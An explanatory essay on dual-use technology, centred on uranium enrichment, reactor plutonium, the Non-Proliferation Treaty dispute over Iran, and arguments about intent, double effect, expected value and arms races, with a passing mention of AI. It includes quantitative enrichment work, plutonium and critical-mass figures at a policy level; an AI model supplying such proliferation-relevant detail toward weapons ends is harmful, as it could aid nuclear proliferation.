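# Dual-use technology: whether to pursue capabilities that can also do harm, from atomic energy to AI

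## What dual use means, and why atomic energy is the standard example

Dual-use technology is technology with both civilian and military uses or, in a wider sense, with both beneficial and harmful ones. Examples include uranium centrifuges, some industrial solvents, some research on viruses and a good deal of software. When a government or a company wants such a technology and others object, supporters often make two arguments. One is that having the capability does not show an intention to do harm. The other is that an adversary will build it anyway, so one had better build it too. Both arguments now figure in debates about artificial intelligence, but most of the evidence on them comes from atomic energy, where a single plant can supply power stations or bombs.

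The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in southern Ohio enriched uranium for both weapons and power plants. It began producing for nuclear weapons in 1956, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form that most reactors and all uranium bombs need. The Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment* describes how the plant raised that share to 97.65 per cent for the weapons programme by sending uranium gas through more than 4,000 stages in three huge buildings. In the mid-1960s the plant stopped enriching uranium to that level and began producing fuel for naval reactors and civilian power plants. From 1991 until production ended in 2001, it made only low-enriched uranium for commercial power plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background*.

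Portsmouth switched from supplying bombs to supplying power stations, but governments worry about the opposite switch. Urenco USA's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, enriches uranium for power stations and has the capacity to meet about a third of American demand for enrichment (Urenco USA, 2026). It uses gas centrifuges, and a country that has mastered these can rearrange them to produce either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Uranium Enrichment*, 2021).

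### Two senses of the term

The older sense of "dual use" comes from export control and refers to things with both civilian and military uses. European law still uses this sense. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* defines dual-use items this way and includes software and technology among them. For example, thiodiglycol is a common solvent occasionally used in cosmetics and microscopy, but *Defining dual use research* (The Conversation, 2017) notes that it is also used to make mustard gas.

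The wider sense, covering beneficial and harmful uses, took hold after 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a lethal version of the virus that causes mousepox. In *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), an ethics professor at the University of Pennsylvania used that virus to show how research can be dual use in the wider sense but hardly at all in the older one. So lethal a poxvirus could obviously harm people, but its military value is doubtful because it would be hard to control after release. A drug that treats post-traumatic stress disorder in soldiers is the reverse case, because its military use is beneficial.

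The wider sense of dual use is hard to limit. On the view that Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, labels intentionalist, virtually any object qualifies, even a brick, because everything depends on what someone intends to do with it. Miller (2018), in *Concept of Dual Use*, limits the term to harm that involves weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or is large in scale, whether or not it serves a military purpose. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, would instead consider whether anyone actually has the capacity and willingness to use the thing for bad ends. This test has practical appeal for a regulator with many items to review and few staff. But it builds a judgement about people's intentions into the definition, so anyone who then asks whether a dual-use capability reveals bad intent has already assumed part of the answer. Miller's definition avoids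 this problem.

In atomic energy the two senses lie close together, so people easily take "civilian" to mean good and "military" to mean bad. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, objected to this in a talk in December 1967. In *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*, Wohlstetter (1968) argued that some civilian uses have a large potential for war, while some military forces make peace more stable and give countries without the bomb a reason not to acquire it. In *Research and Use of Nuclear Energy*, the historian Kant (2022) adds that each side in a confrontation tends to think its own weapons good and the enemy's similar ones evil. Kant also notes that countries disagree even about reactors. Germany judged their side effects bad enough to give them up, while other countries are still building them.

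### From uranium to fuel and to bombs

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The two are isotopes, atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. They are almost identical chemically but react differently when struck by neutrons, as the physicist John Holdren (2026) explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. When a free neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits into two large fragments, releasing a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons. This process is called fission. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so it cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, and too much of it will prevent one.

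A reactor keeps the chain reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, the number of neutrons in a bomb can double 80 times in a millionth of a second, and the fission of one kilogram of material releases as much energy as about 18,000 tons of high explosive. Most power reactors can use fuel with a low concentration of uranium-235 because the water in them slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Bombs depend on fast neutrons and need a much higher concentration. Below about 6 per cent uranium-235, no quantity of uranium will explode. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, put the threshold for a weapon of practical size at 20 per cent, which is also where the category of highly enriched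 uranium begins. Weapon designers prefer 90 per cent or more because a higher concentration reduces the critical mass, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Ordinary power-station fuel is therefore not bomb material, but the plant that enriches it is a worry because it could also enrich uranium for weapons.

Separating the isotopes in that plant is laborious because they differ in mass by only about one per cent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine achieves so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, in which each machine passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

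Nuclear reactors also produce plutonium, which offers another route to the bomb. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays over hours and days into neptunium-239 and then plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. Some of it fissions in the reactor and adds to the power output, and the rest stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Technicians can separate this plutonium chemically, using remote handling behind heavy shielding, in a process called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can go into new fuel or into weapons. The IAEA estimates that a first-generation implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its core, needs 8 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

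Plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons, though many in the nuclear industry used to think it couldn't. About a quarter of it is plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early. IPFM estimates that this cuts the yield of a simple implosion design roughly tenfold, but to no less than the equivalent of about 1,000 tons of explosive, which would still devastate a city centre. Newer designs hardly depend on the isotope mix. A large reactor takes in some 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year by Holdren's figures, and about 1 per cent of the spent fuel is plutonium. That is 200 kilograms a year, or enough for 25 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which gives the 1 per cent figure, nevertheless says that plutonium would take a very long time to accumulate. The main obstacle is reprocessing the fuel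 to extract the plutonium, which Holdren rates as more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

### How much of the work is already in reactor fuel

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose that F kilograms of feed go into a plant, and that P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of depleted waste come out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* gives the formula:

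SWU = W·V(x_w) + P·V(x_p) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

Here x_w, x_p and x_f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the waste, the product and the feed. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either one, so the total measures how much sorting the plant has done, whatever technology it uses.

Holdren considers an enrichment plant that leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, a typical choice. Making one kilogram of uranium at 93 per cent, the level weapon designers are said to favour, takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and 202 separative work units (SWU). Uranium at 5 per cent, the usual level for power reactors, takes 7.29 SWU per kilogram, and making a kilogram at 93 per cent requires 19.7 kilograms of it as feed. Producing that feed takes 143.6 SWU. Enriching it to 93 per cent takes another 58, so 71 per cent of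 the work is done by the time the uranium reaches the usual level for reactor fuel.

The table gives the same calculation for other levels. The figures for 5, 60 and 93 per cent are Holdren's, and those for 10 and 20 per cent follow from the formula under the same assumptions.

| Uranium-235 | Where it occurs | SWU per kg, from natural uranium | Kg needed to make 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
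|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0 | 232 | 0% |
| 5% | Most power reactors | 7.3 | 19.7 | 71% |
| 10% | Upper limit of a new grade of power-reactor fuel | 17.5 | 9.6 | 83% |
| 20% | Threshold of highly enriched uranium | 38.7 | 4.7 | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's highest level before the strikes of June 2025 | 127 | 1.55 | 97% |
| 93% | Weapons | 202 | 1 | 100% |

The column of weights explains the result, because enrichment is mainly the removal of uranium-238. By the time the product reaches 5 per cent, the plant has discarded 212 of the original 232 kilograms. Going from 60 to 93 per cent removes about half a kilogram more and takes 5.3 SWU.

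Commercial production of the fuel in the 10 per cent row is recent. The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA produces first commercial LEU+ in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the Eunice plant, which is licensed to enrich up to that level, finished its first cylinder of the new grade in November 2026. The fuel is meant to let reactors run longer between refuellings, but a stock of it would be much closer to weapons grade than a stock at 5 per cent.

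Scale matters as much as concentration. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, the output of some 2,900 modern centrifuges. Starting from natural uranium, the same machines could do the enrichment for about 15 simple gun-type bombs a year at 50 kilograms each, or about 30 implosion bombs at 25 kilograms each. Eunice, with its 4.3 million SWU a year, could in principle do it for more than 400 gun-type bombs. These figures are upper limits. The operator would have to rearrange the cascades and break the terms of the licence, and someone would still have to build the weapons. Respectable estimates for Iran put that last step at a month to a year after it has the material. Still, a bomb takes much less enrichment than a civilian power programme, so a country that can enrich uranium for power can also enrich enough for a bomb.

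### Why atomic energy, and which questions to ask of it

Few technologies let anyone measure the overlap between peaceful and military use in this way, and that alone would make atomic energy a natural test case. Anyone hoping to control atomic energy also knows to watch uranium, which a board of consultants to the U.S. State Department, whose five members included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, identified in 1946 as the only natural substance able to maintain a chain reaction. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* observes that nuclear technology has spread much less widely than biological and information technology, which have spread around the globe. Even so, every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce material for weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026)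 estimates that at the beginning of 2025 the world had 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, a significant fraction of it in weapons or available for them.

The board also recognised that the overlap undermines trust between nations. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If nations merely promise not to make bombs, their good faith is the only guarantee, and each has grounds to suspect its neighbours. That suspicion gives a nation a motive to start secret work of its own.

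Arguments about such suspicions often confuse three separate questions. The first is what a capability shows about its owner's aims. That depends on how much more likely the owner would be to build a plant of this kind and size if it wanted a bomb than if it wanted electricity. The best-known dispute of this kind is over Iran's enrichment programme.

The owner's motives may matter little to the separate question of whether anyone should develop the technology at all. Wohlstetter warned that if breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume, spread as fast as American officials expected, the world might hold a million bombs' worth of civilian plutonium soon after 2000. No inspection could rule out the diversion of a small percentage of it, which would be enough to cause serious trouble. This risk would exist even if every government that built a reactor wanted only electricity.

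Another question is whether a particular actor should develop the technology, which depends on what others already have and what they will do next. Someone may think the world would be safer with no enrichment plants and still want their own country to have one for as long as its rivals do. A good answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, proof that the plant at Eunice is no sign of a weapons programme would not show that the world needs more enrichment.

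People have taken four positions on whether to pursue such technologies. The first is that an actor may develop a capability with real peaceful uses, because possessing it is not in itself evidence of malicious intent. The second is that an actor should build even a dangerous capability if an adversary is going to build it anyway. The third is that an actor should refuse to build some capabilities, whatever its rivals do. The fourth, held by Barnard and colleagues, is that development should go ahead only if its dangerous parts are under international control.

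## The argument that a dangerous capability does not prove bad intent

A government that other countries suspect of wanting a bomb often responds by distinguishing its capabilities from its intentions. In 2004 Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, described the choice as "Yes to peaceful nuclear technology, no to atomic weapons", according to PBS's *Iran Starts Enriching Uranium Against U.N. Wishes* (2004). *The nuclear pretext and the politics of perpetual pressure*, published in November 2026 by the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, makes the argument more fully. It mainly argues that a country's "technological capability is not proof of its intention to build a bomb". Enriching uranium, producing weapons-grade material, engineering an explosive device and making it deliverable are separate stages, and the ability to complete one does not establish a decision to go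 on to the next. The article adds that even American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

The argument is serious, whoever makes it. If the ability to make bomb material proved an intention to build a bomb, every country with an enrichment plant would have that intention. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, opposes the spread of such plants, but his *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong* (2026) lists Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, the Netherlands and Germany among the countries that the United States and others have allowed to make nuclear fuel. Of these six, only South Africa built bombs.

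There is also a point about fairness. No government can prove that it will never want a bomb. If the capability alone condemns it, an honest government can clear its name only by giving up the technology, while the states that already have bombs keep theirs. Some countries call this "nuclear apartheid", as Jonas and Braunstein (2018) note in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*

### The "inalienable right" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

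Governments that make this argument usually appeal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which has 191 parties and recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Article I forbids those five from handing over nuclear weapons or helping other countries make them. Article II forbids the other parties from making or acquiring such weapons, and Article III puts their nuclear programmes under safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II".

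Iran reads this right broadly. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claimed a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", which would include enrichment and reprocessing. It wanted the treaty's members to declare that worries about proliferation "shall not, in any way, restrict" that right. Pandey (2026) reports in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* that the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, also assert a sovereign right to choose their own fuel-cycle policies, though in accordance with their treaty obligations. The broad reading has a precedent. Iran Daily, another Iranian newspaper, quotes Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the IAEA's board, who recalled that until the mid-1970s one could sum up the treaty as "nuclear explosions were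 banned, and everything else was allowed".

The United States rejects the claim that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives Iran a right to enrich uranium. In April 2026 its representative at the treaty's review conference called that right "imaginary". Sokolski defends the American view from the record of the negotiations in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*. In 1967 several developing countries proposed amendments guaranteeing access to the whole fuel cycle, and the negotiators turned them down. Delegates from Sweden, Britain and Burma argued that making fuel brings a country so close to a bomb that inspectors could not detect a diversion in time. If they were right, enrichment should not count as peaceful, whatever the country intends. Senior officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama nevertheless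 conceded that Iran had the right to enrich, which Sokolski calls "dead wrong".

*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) takes a position between the two. Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the State Department, finds that the treaty gives no right to any particular technology but generally permits enrichment that does not serve weapons. During the negotiations, American diplomats told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. These assurances carry unusual weight because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the text together. The failed amendments show that the negotiators refused to guarantee access to enrichment, not that they outlawed it. This reading fits the record best. It means that a country may enrich while it keeps its other obligations,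 but nobody has to sell it centrifuges, and the UN Security Council may still impose sanctions if it breaks the rules.

The treaty's members have not settled the matter. Their conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

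### Whether a "peaceful purpose" depends on intent

The treaty never defines "peaceful purposes". If a purpose is an aim, the right depends on what a government intends, and the intent argument becomes a legal defence. If it is a use, inspectors need only check what a plant produces. Jonas and Braunstein consider this difference very important, although the treaty uses "purposes" and "uses" interchangeably.

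The definition leaves room for disagreement over fuel for nuclear submarines. The fuel serves a military purpose, but it is neither a weapon nor an explosive device, so Articles I and II do not forbid it. The United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military, but Jonas and Braunstein would exclude submarine fuel from peaceful purposes.

The lawyer Eldon Greenberg, whom they quote, proposed a way to judge an activity's purpose without knowing anyone's intentions. He would presume that the purpose is weapons if the activity carries a great risk of spreading them, has no reasonable civilian justification, and nobody can be certain safeguards would work. American diplomats used part of this test when they complained at the close of the 2026 conference that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with "no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh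 NPT Review Conference*.

Goodman presumes the opposite, that activities under safeguards are peaceful until a government diverts material or works in secret. That presumption would protect a country that enriches far more uranium than its reactors need but hides nothing. Greenberg's test would count against the same country once inspectors could no longer be sure of catching a diversion. Under both tests, however, outsiders may infer a government's purpose from what it does and need not accept the purpose it states.

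### No proof, or no evidence

The argument has a weak form, that a dangerous capability does not prove bad intent, and a strong form, that it is not even evidence of bad intent. If the strong form is right, learning that a country has built a centrifuge plant should not change anyone's estimate of its aims.

The weak form of the argument, that an enrichment plant does not prove a government wants a bomb, is true, as Japan and Germany show. The strong form, that the plant is no evidence at all, would be true only if a government that wanted a bomb were no more likely to build the plant than one that wanted electricity. That is generally hard to believe, because a government that wants a uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium, which few countries will sell it, whereas one that wants electricity can buy reactor fuel abroad. The plant is therefore some evidence of intent, though how much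 depends on its size and circumstances.

The Tehran Times article mostly keeps to the weak form of the argument. It says only that the capacity to make weapons-grade material does not "automatically establish" a decision to build a weapon, and it accepts that enrichment to 60 per cent is a matter of "legitimate concern". But it also treats the nuclear issue as a convenient justification for pressure on Iran, which the weak form cannot support. Suppose that a new plant raises an outsider's estimate that its owner wants a bomb from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. This is far from proof, but it is a good reason to send inspectors and hold back centrifuge parts. The American view of nuclear exports does not require proof either. According to New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, suppliers should withhold help if they "believe" that a country is pursuing weapons.

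The weak form of the argument is enough to rebut a claim that a government has already decided to build a bomb. It is also a serious objection to military attack, because anyone who bombs a country on a 30 per cent suspicion will usually hit one with no such plan. But to resist inspections and export controls, a government needs either the strong form or a right that holds however suspicious others become. Iran's mission in Vienna claims such a right, but on Goodman's reading the treaty does not contain one.

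### From innocent aims to permission to build

Even if the argument succeeds and everyone agrees that a government building an enrichment plant wants only electricity, that alone does not show that the government should build it. The plant may outlast the government. Sokolski points out that a reactor may run for 80 years, and American and other Western nuclear staff worked in Iran only until the revolution of 1979, when the new rulers threw them out. Ministers can also change their minds, and thieves can steal material even from a peaceful owner.

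One possible basis for this argument is that technology is morally neutral. A centrifuge has no aims, the reasoning goes, so praise and blame belong only to the people who use it, and a well-meaning builder does nothing wrong. The political theorist Langdon Winner disputed this view in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that some technologies favour certain political orders whatever their users want. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which he argued is so lethal that it needs a centralised and strictly hierarchical chain of command. He also argued that if power companies recycled plutonium on a large scale, the fear of theft would push governments towards background checks and surveillance, which would restrict civil liberties even though nobody had set out to do so.

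Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular political order from those that are only more compatible with it. Plutonium recycling fits better in the second category, since France has reprocessed spent fuel for decades and remains a democracy. Winner's point also concerns power within a society more than the risk of war. It still weakens the argument that technology is neutral, because it shows that building something can have predictable effects whatever anyone intends. Enrichment gives a simpler reason for doubt, because making reactor fuel is already most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, so the plant brings whoever controls it closer to a bomb. Someone who agrees that a centrifuge has no values can still object to it for that reason.

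People can reject the idea that technology is neutral and still distinguish between its uses. A damaged nuclear reactor can contaminate a region, but ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, and that difference matters when deciding what to build. The Carnegie Council's *Competing Moral Claims over the Nuclear Power-Weapons Crossover* (2016) contains the argument that no distinction is possible between nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants in terms of catastrophic humanitarian harm, which goes too far.

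### The doctrine of double effect

A more careful attempt to fill the gap comes from Catholic moral thought. Thomas Aquinas held that a private person must never kill intentionally, yet allowed killing in self-defence on the ground that the defender intends only to survive and merely foresees the attacker's death. Later writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke examines in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). Under the doctrine, a person may cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend if four conditions hold:

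1. The act itself is morally good or at least indifferent.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act, not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

Suppose a company builds a power reactor abroad, foreseeing that the customer may one day extract plutonium from the spent fuel for bombs. Building the reactor meets the first condition, unless one thinks reactors are wrong in themselves. For the second, Uniacke asks whether the person's purpose would still succeed if the harm never happened. The company's purpose would, because it would still have its fee and the customer would still have electricity. The company also meets the third condition, because the electricity comes from the reactor's heat and does not depend on a bomb. A government that wanted the reactor so that it could protect itself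 with a bomb would fail the second and third conditions.

That leaves the fourth condition, whether the electricity is worth the risk of the bomb. The argument about intent does not help answer this, because good intentions do not make a foreseen bomb any less destructive.

Uniacke doubts that dual-use cases are standard examples of double effect. In a standard example, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves away from a group of children, knowing that the car will probably hit a pedestrian. The harm is direct and close to certain. The reactor company, by contrast, often cannot tell how likely a bomb is, and someone else would have to decide to build it. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, adds that the doctrine fits poorly when "dual use" means only that a technology has both civilian and military uses, because people may then regard both uses as benefits.

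Even so, Uniacke does not excuse the company on the grounds that someone else makes the bomb. Uniacke holds that people are answerable for another person's wrongdoing if they could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or the opportunity. A bartender, for example, can expect that some customer will eventually drive home drunk. Someone who supplied the means also has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm. For the reactor company, this might mean supplying the fuel and taking it back after use, so that the customer never has a stock of plutonium. Uniacke ends by asking whether these conclusions require the doctrine. Perhaps they don't, but they show that an innocent builder who foresees misuse has a greater duty to prevent it than one who could not have foreseen it.

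### Weighing the benefits against the chance of misuse

The fourth condition requires a comparison but does not include a method for making it. Douglas examines one method in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, another chapter of the same book. For each option, a decision-maker multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

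In Douglas's example, a scientist is considering research that would probably show how to make a flu virus spread through the air. If the project goes ahead, there is a 50 per cent chance of a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. Douglas treats the two events as independent, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Net lives saved | Probability × lives |
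|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **−2,500** |

Pursuing the project has a negative expected value and abandoning it has an expected value of zero, so the method favours abandoning it, even though the scientist means well and an attack is unlikely. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected value of pursuing the project is 2,500 − 100,000p, so it is worth pursuing only if p is below 2.5 per cent.

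The same calculation shows that a builder's good intentions may make little difference. The stakes are unchanged, but the project is now a plant rather than research, and its builder would certainly never misuse it. If there is a 3 per cent chance that a later government will misuse the plant and an independent 1 per cent chance that thieves will, the chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or just under 4 per cent. The expected result is a loss of about 1,470 lives.

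Often nobody knows p. If experts can say only that it lies between 1 and 10 per cent, the expected value could be anything from a gain of 1,500 lives to a loss of 7,500. The method then cannot settle the decision, but it does show that the decision depends on whether p is above or below 2.5 per cent. For greater harms, even this may be impossible to find out. If the attack would kill 10 million people, the threshold drops to one in 4,000, and experience offers little basis for distinguishing a risk of one in 4,000 from a risk of one in 40,000.

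Michael Smithson, a psychologist who also contributed to Rappert and Selgelid's book, explains that giving every possibility the same probability is an unreliable way to deal with ignorance, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A list with only "misuse" and "no misuse" makes the probability of misuse one half. Dividing misuse into theft and diversion by a government raises it to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about the plant.

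Douglas concedes that such uncertainty limits the method, and suggests using the best available estimates but treating the total as an imperfect guide. A decision-maker might reasonably prefer an option whose odds are better known, or one with less risk of disaster. The method can also account for intentions by giving less weight to harms that a person foresees but does not intend. If the scientist counts deaths in an attack at half weight, the expected value in Douglas's example rises from −2,500 to zero. But someone would have to justify that weighting to the people whose lives would count for less.

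The example also assumes that nobody else will make the discovery if the scientist declines, but Douglas notes that someone else often might. The scientist then has to judge how much more likely a vaccine and an attack would be if they went ahead than if they declined. If a rival is certain to do the same work at the same time, the project may change those chances very little.

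## The argument for building because an adversary will

People may pursue a dangerous project mainly because they expect a rival to do the same work anyway. Physicists reasoned this way about the atomic bomb before anyone knew whether it would work.

On 2 August 1939, a month before war broke out in Europe, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium very soon. He thought it "much less certain" that this would lead to powerful bombs, and they might be too heavy for aircraft, but a single one carried by boat could destroy a port. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, look for a supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments that had outgrown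 university budgets.

Einstein mentioned German activity only at the end of his letter to Roosevelt. He had heard that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and he knew that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. This was thin evidence of a bomb project, because a government that wanted nuclear power or was preparing for war might also have kept its uranium. But it was enough to justify research and a search for ore, and Einstein did not ask for a bomb. The economist Alexander Sachs, who had worked on the letter with Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard, handed it to Roosevelt on 11 October, according to the U.S. National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*.

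In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235 could make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. They did not know of anyone in Germany who had had the same idea. But the relevant data were all in print, and a plant for separating the isotopes could be small enough to escape notice, so Britain could not count on finding out about a German project. No shelters would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so Britain had to start before it knew whether Germany had a bomb.

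Frisch and Peierls wanted production to begin even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. They suspected it was unsuitable for British use because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* treats their passage on the counter-threat as an early statement of mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. This works only if the enemy believes the threat, which would be a bluff if Britain was certain never to use the bomb.

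### The four premises

The argument that Frisch and Peierls made has four premises:

1. The weapon is feasible.
2. The rival will build it.
3. It would be disastrous if only the rival had it.
4. Building it first, or alongside the rival, would prevent that disaster.

The first premise was true, but Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb far easier to make than it was. The technical part of *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* gives a critical mass of only 600 grams. A 1994 note explains that they had assumed too large a cross-section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron. The real cross-section is about a third of theirs, so neutrons travel about three times as far before they hit a nucleus. The smallest sphere that can explode therefore has about three times the radius and 3³, or roughly 30, times the mass. They estimated that 100,000 separation tubes would yield 100 grams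 of uranium-235 a day, enough by their figures for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. With 30 times the mass, each bomb would take ten months. The mistake also made a German bomb look easier, so it falsely strengthened both premises.

The second premise was the weakest. Frisch and Peierls wrote that earlier discussions seemed to have overlooked the use of nearly pure uranium-235, and they admitted it was "quite possible" that German physicists had overlooked it too. They asked the government to keep their report secret because a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. Starting a British project therefore carried some risk of prompting the German project it was meant to answer. Frisch and Peierls also suggested ways to find out more, such as tracking German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation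 method. Germany never came close to a bomb, but nobody in Britain could have known that in 1940.

People often state this premise with far more confidence than Frisch and Peierls did. In an article on the seventieth anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, the risk-analysis firm RANE (2015) argued that military AI research "cannot be halted", just as nuclear research could not, and that staying at the forefront is "paramount for nations in competition". But even if nobody can halt research, a particular adversary might not build a particular weapon. Physicists all over the world learned about fission, and most countries that could have built a bomb have not done so.

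The fourth premise requires the rival to know about the counter-threat, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Britain could hide its work while it was catching up, but it would have to reveal the bomb, or at least let Germany suspect it, before the bomb could deter Germany.

### How sure one must be of the rival's restraint

The third premise explains how Frisch and Peierls could ask for a bomb to be produced when they knew so little about Germany. If facing a German bomb without having one would be bad enough, even a modest chance of a German bomb might justify building one. Game theory offers a way to calculate how large that chance must be. The table below gives illustrative values for one side, with higher numbers being better.

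| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the rival refrains, and suppose for now that one's own choice does not affect it. Refraining has an expected value of 4q. Building has an expected value of 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Refraining is better only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, so q must exceed two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will refrain should build, since building is worth 2.6 and refraining only 2.4, even though its first choice is for neither side to build.

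In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis calls this kind of situation a Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis compares catching the stag to mutual disarmament. Everyone likes that outcome best, but each hunter will leave if he doubts that the others will stay.

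Now suppose that building alone is worth 5, perhaps because a government with the only bomb could dictate terms to its rival.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 2 |

Building now gives a government 5 instead of 4 if its rival refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival builds. It should therefore build even if it is certain that its rival will refrain. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both governments follow this reasoning, each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

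Disputes about the competition argument are often disputes about which of these tables applies. If the first applies, each side needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back, and a visible act of restraint may provide it. If the second applies, confidence doesn't help, because a trusting rival is easier to exploit. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for building. Jervis adds that cooperation can also make sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely. This offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a rival with the only bomb would win outright, since there would be no later round in which to respond.

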